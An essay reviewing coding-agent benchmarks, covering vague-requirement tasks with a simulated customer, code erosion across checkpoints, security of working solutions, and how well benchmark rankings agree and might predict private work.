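Restoring a feature leaves out part of developing one, which is deciding what to build. Suppose a shop's owner complains that customers abandon their baskets. A developer might suggest discount codes, cheaper delivery or a shorter checkout, or might find that the payment page is broken. In a masked-repository task, someone has already made that choice, and the agent receives a description of the feature to restore.

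No benchmark discussed here tests this choice. Building one would be hard because tests need a correct answer, and whether discount codes were a good idea depends on how customers respond. Benchmark designers have made more progress with the next step, in which a customer knows roughly what to ask for but leaves out most of the details.

In *ICAE-Bench*, Peng, Huang and colleagues (2026) built 480 such tasks from open-source projects in 12 programming languages. They wrote a detailed requirements document for each project, averaging about 6,800 tokens, then cut it down to a vague request averaging about 280 tokens. For example, a request might ask for a program that reads a certain kind of file without listing the formats it must accept or saying how it should treat damaged files.

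A second language model plays the customer. The agent can ask it up to 16 questions, and each reply covers at most three of the missing details. The customer can use only answers the designers prepared, so it can't invent requirements or reveal the original code. The agent then builds the whole program from an empty workspace, and the graders check only the program's outputs.

The best of six models, Claude Opus 4.8, passed 38.2% of the test cases, and GPT-5.5 passed 37.2%. Depending on the model, only one to 13 of the 480 programs passed every test.

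Experiments on 50 of the smaller tasks suggest that poor communication is not to blame for these results. With 16 questions, the model GLM-5.1 uncovered 63.8% of the hidden requirements and passed 37.4% of the tests. With 24 questions, it uncovered 71.4% but passed only 34.4% of the tests. Peng and colleagues then returned to 16 questions and put some example tests in the workspace as ready-to-run files, whose contents the agent could already obtain by asking. Its pass rate rose to 61.8%, although it uncovered slightly fewer requirements than before.

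GLM-5.1's main difficulty was therefore turning answers into working code and checking the result. Masked-repository tasks test both skills. When they supply a full instruction, they leave out part of a developer's job, but ICAE-Bench gives little reason to think this omission hides the agents' main weakness. The evidence comes from one model and an unusually cooperative customer, who is never mistaken and never changes their mind.

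### Living with earlier decisions

A developer who restores discount codes badly will have trouble when the owner later asks for expiry dates, and then for limits on each customer. FeatureArc showed that agents often fail to extend features they wrote themselves. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tested the same ability on code that agents wrote from scratch, and also measured how the quality of the code changed.

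One benchmark has 36 programming problems, divided into 196 stages called checkpoints. The agent writes a small program for the first checkpoint and extends it at each later one. The specification describes only the program's commands or endpoints and the replies they should give, so the agent chooses the whole internal design and has to work with it at later checkpoints. In the original experiment, none of 15 agents solved any problem from beginning to end, and the best passed 14.8% of the checkpoints.

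A later leaderboard, Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench*, includes models from the second half of 2026. GPT-6 Astra, run in Codex at a very high reasoning setting, has the highest score at 16.3%. It solved 32 checkpoints, three more than GPT-5.5.

This strict score counts a checkpoint only if the agent has also solved every earlier one in the same problem. The leading agent scores below 18.4% (36 of 196), which is what an agent would get by solving only the first checkpoint of every problem. GPT-6 Astra passes 31.6% of checkpoints when graded only on the current checkpoint's tests, and 69.4% when graded only on the tests of that checkpoint's core behaviour. So agents usually get the main function working but miss less common cases, and under the strict score each checkpoint they fail this way also rules out every later one in the problem.

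The leaderboard measures declining quality partly through *erosion*, the share of a program's complexity that lies in its most complicated functions. Each function f has a mass:

mass(f) = CC(f) × √SLOC(f)

CC is the function's cyclomatic complexity, which counts the separate paths through it, and SLOC is its number of lines of code. Erosion is the fraction of the program's total mass that comes from functions with a CC above 10. Suppose a program has one function with a CC of 20 and 100 lines, giving a mass of 200, and five functions each with a CC of 4 and 25 lines, giving a mass of 20 each. Its erosion is 200/300, or 0.67.

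Orlanski and colleagues compared the agents' code with 473 open-source Python repositories. The agents' code was 2.0 times as eroded and 2.3 times as verbose. The human projects also got worse over time, but less often and by smaller amounts.

The leaderboard doesn't show that erosion, the buildup of long, tangled functions, causes the agents' failures. GPT-6 Sol, at a medium reasoning setting, produced the most eroded code of all 34 runs, with an erosion score of 0.789, and solved 15.3% of the checkpoints. A run with GPT-5.4 produced the least eroded code, with a score of 0.280, and solved 9.2%. The better model may be able to cope with worse code. The problems, which have three to eight checkpoints, may also be too short for the full effects of poor structure to appear.

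Snorkel AI points out that when a benchmark starts from an existing repository, the surrounding code reflects earlier human decisions. An agent that restores an endpoint benefits from a structure it might not have been able to design.

### Working code that isn't safe

Security differs from the other omissions because designers of masked-repository tasks can measure it by adding the right tests. Zhao and colleagues did this for SusVibes, which has both functional and security tests.

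Claude Sonnet 4 with the SWE-agent scaffold produced working features for about 106 of the 186 tasks (57.0%), but only 22 of those solutions (11.8% of all tasks) were also secure. An ordinary masked benchmark would have counted all 106 as successes.

The other combinations of model and scaffold had the same problem, and none produced code that was both working and secure for more than 12.9% of tasks. Gemini 3 Pro with SWE-agent reached that figure, although it solved far fewer tasks than Claude Sonnet 4 when security didn't count.

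Asking the agent to think about security first improved security only slightly. Zhao and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4 a list of weakness types and had it choose the relevant ones before writing any code. Its score for solutions that were both working and secure rose to 14.5%, but its score for working solutions fell to 50.0%. Some solutions that had been both correct and secure stopped working. The agent also chose about seven types of weakness per task, although the average task had only 1.1.

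Newer agents write working code far more often. On its extended version of the benchmark, Endor Labs found that 91.1% of Claude Opus 4.7's solutions in Cursor worked, and 22.9% were both working and secure. For GPT-5.5 in Cursor, the figures were 87.2% and 23.5%. Claude Fable 5.1 has since scored highest on both measures.

The share of working solutions that were secure rose only from about 21% for Claude Sonnet 4 in the original study to 25% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 27% for GPT-5.5. An agent's ability to restore features has therefore been a poor guide to whether it restores them safely. Endor Labs sells security products and benefits from alarming results, but the original academic study found a similar pattern.

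Some of the recent gains may also come from models recalling the original code. Endor Labs excludes certain tasks from its scores and uses them to detect this recall. In the run that put Claude Fable 5.1 first, the sequence of edits contained signs of recall that comparing the finished code would not have shown.

### A narrow test can still be useful

Designers of masked benchmarks can accept most of these criticisms. A masked benchmark might rank agents correctly and show where they fail, even if it covers only part of software development. Doctors can likewise use a blood test to compare patients and find out what is wrong, even though it doesn't measure everything about their health.

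The claim that these benchmarks can locate failures is well supported. ABC-Bench separated GPT-5's trouble with Dockerfiles from its ability to write endpoints, giving developers a specific problem to fix. SusVibes revealed a weakness that high functional scores had hidden. But such diagnoses require enough tasks. GPT-5 beat Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 73.3% to 60.0% on ABC-Bench's login and identity tasks. There are only ten of these tasks, so the difference is four successes in 30 attempts.

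The evidence about rankings is mixed. In FeatureArc, agents that did well on the first stage usually did well on the whole feature. A comparison between different benchmarks is less encouraging. Seven models appear on both the FeatureBench Lite leaderboard from Zhou and colleagues and the SlopCodeBench leaderboard from Snorkel AI. The table gives each model's best run, and counts a SlopCodeBench checkpoint as passed if the agent passed all of that checkpoint's own tests:

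| Model | FeatureBench Lite: tests passed | SlopCodeBench: checkpoints passed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 78.2% | 20.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 69.8% | 28.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.5% | 20.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 67.2% | 17.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 66.2% | 25.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 49.4% | 18.9% |
| GLM 5.1 | 44.2% | 13.8% |

The rank correlation between the two columns is about 0.6. GLM 5.1 ranks last on both benchmarks. Claude Opus 4.7 leads easily at restoring features, but both GPT models do better than it at extending their own programs. The two leaderboards use different scaffolds, which could explain some of the difference in rankings.

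Even on one benchmark, the ranking of models can depend on the scaffold. On the smaller set of ICAE-Bench tasks, Peng and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 scored higher than Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code (53.3% to 48.2%) but lower in OpenHands (31.5% to 42.7%). A company that uses another scaffold may therefore get a different ranking from the published one.

### Do the rankings predict private work?

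The most useful evidence would come from comparing agents' scores on masked benchmarks with their performance on real work in private software. A company could randomly assign its engineers' ordinary requests to different agents. Engineers who didn't know which agent had written a change would decide whether to accept it and record how long they spent correcting it. After a few months, the company could count how many changes had caused faults or had to be undone. Researchers would then check whether the agents with the best benchmark scores had also done best at the company.

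CursorBench offers an easier first attempt because its tasks come from real sessions with Cursor's agent. Epoch AI publishes downloadable CursorBench scores, along with the cost and number of steps at each reasoning setting. Researchers could run ABC-Bench on the same models with the same settings to test whether its scores agree with Cursor's private grading, though that grading doesn't directly measure whether a change proved useful.

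Such a study would need many agents. With 11 models, the number in ABC-Bench's main results, an observed correlation of 0.6 would be compatible with a true value from about 0 to 0.88. With 40 models, the range would narrow to about 0.36 to 0.77. One model tested at five reasoning settings wouldn't count as five agents, because its results would be closely related.

The agents would also need to be similar in ability. Almost any programming test would rank Claude Sonnet 4.5 above Qwen3-8B, so including very weak models could produce a high correlation that wouldn't help anyone choose an agent. Companies usually choose among the best few agents, so the study should report how well the benchmark ranks them.

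Even a correct ranking wouldn't show how much work an agent could do alone. The top agent on ABC-Bench, which scored 63.2%, might complete 80% of a company's requests if most were simple, or 20% if most were vague. Researchers could estimate how much an agent would complete by comparing benchmark scores with the share of changes that engineers accepted without corrections. They would have to repeat the comparison as models improved, because a relationship found for 2025 agents might not hold for later ones.
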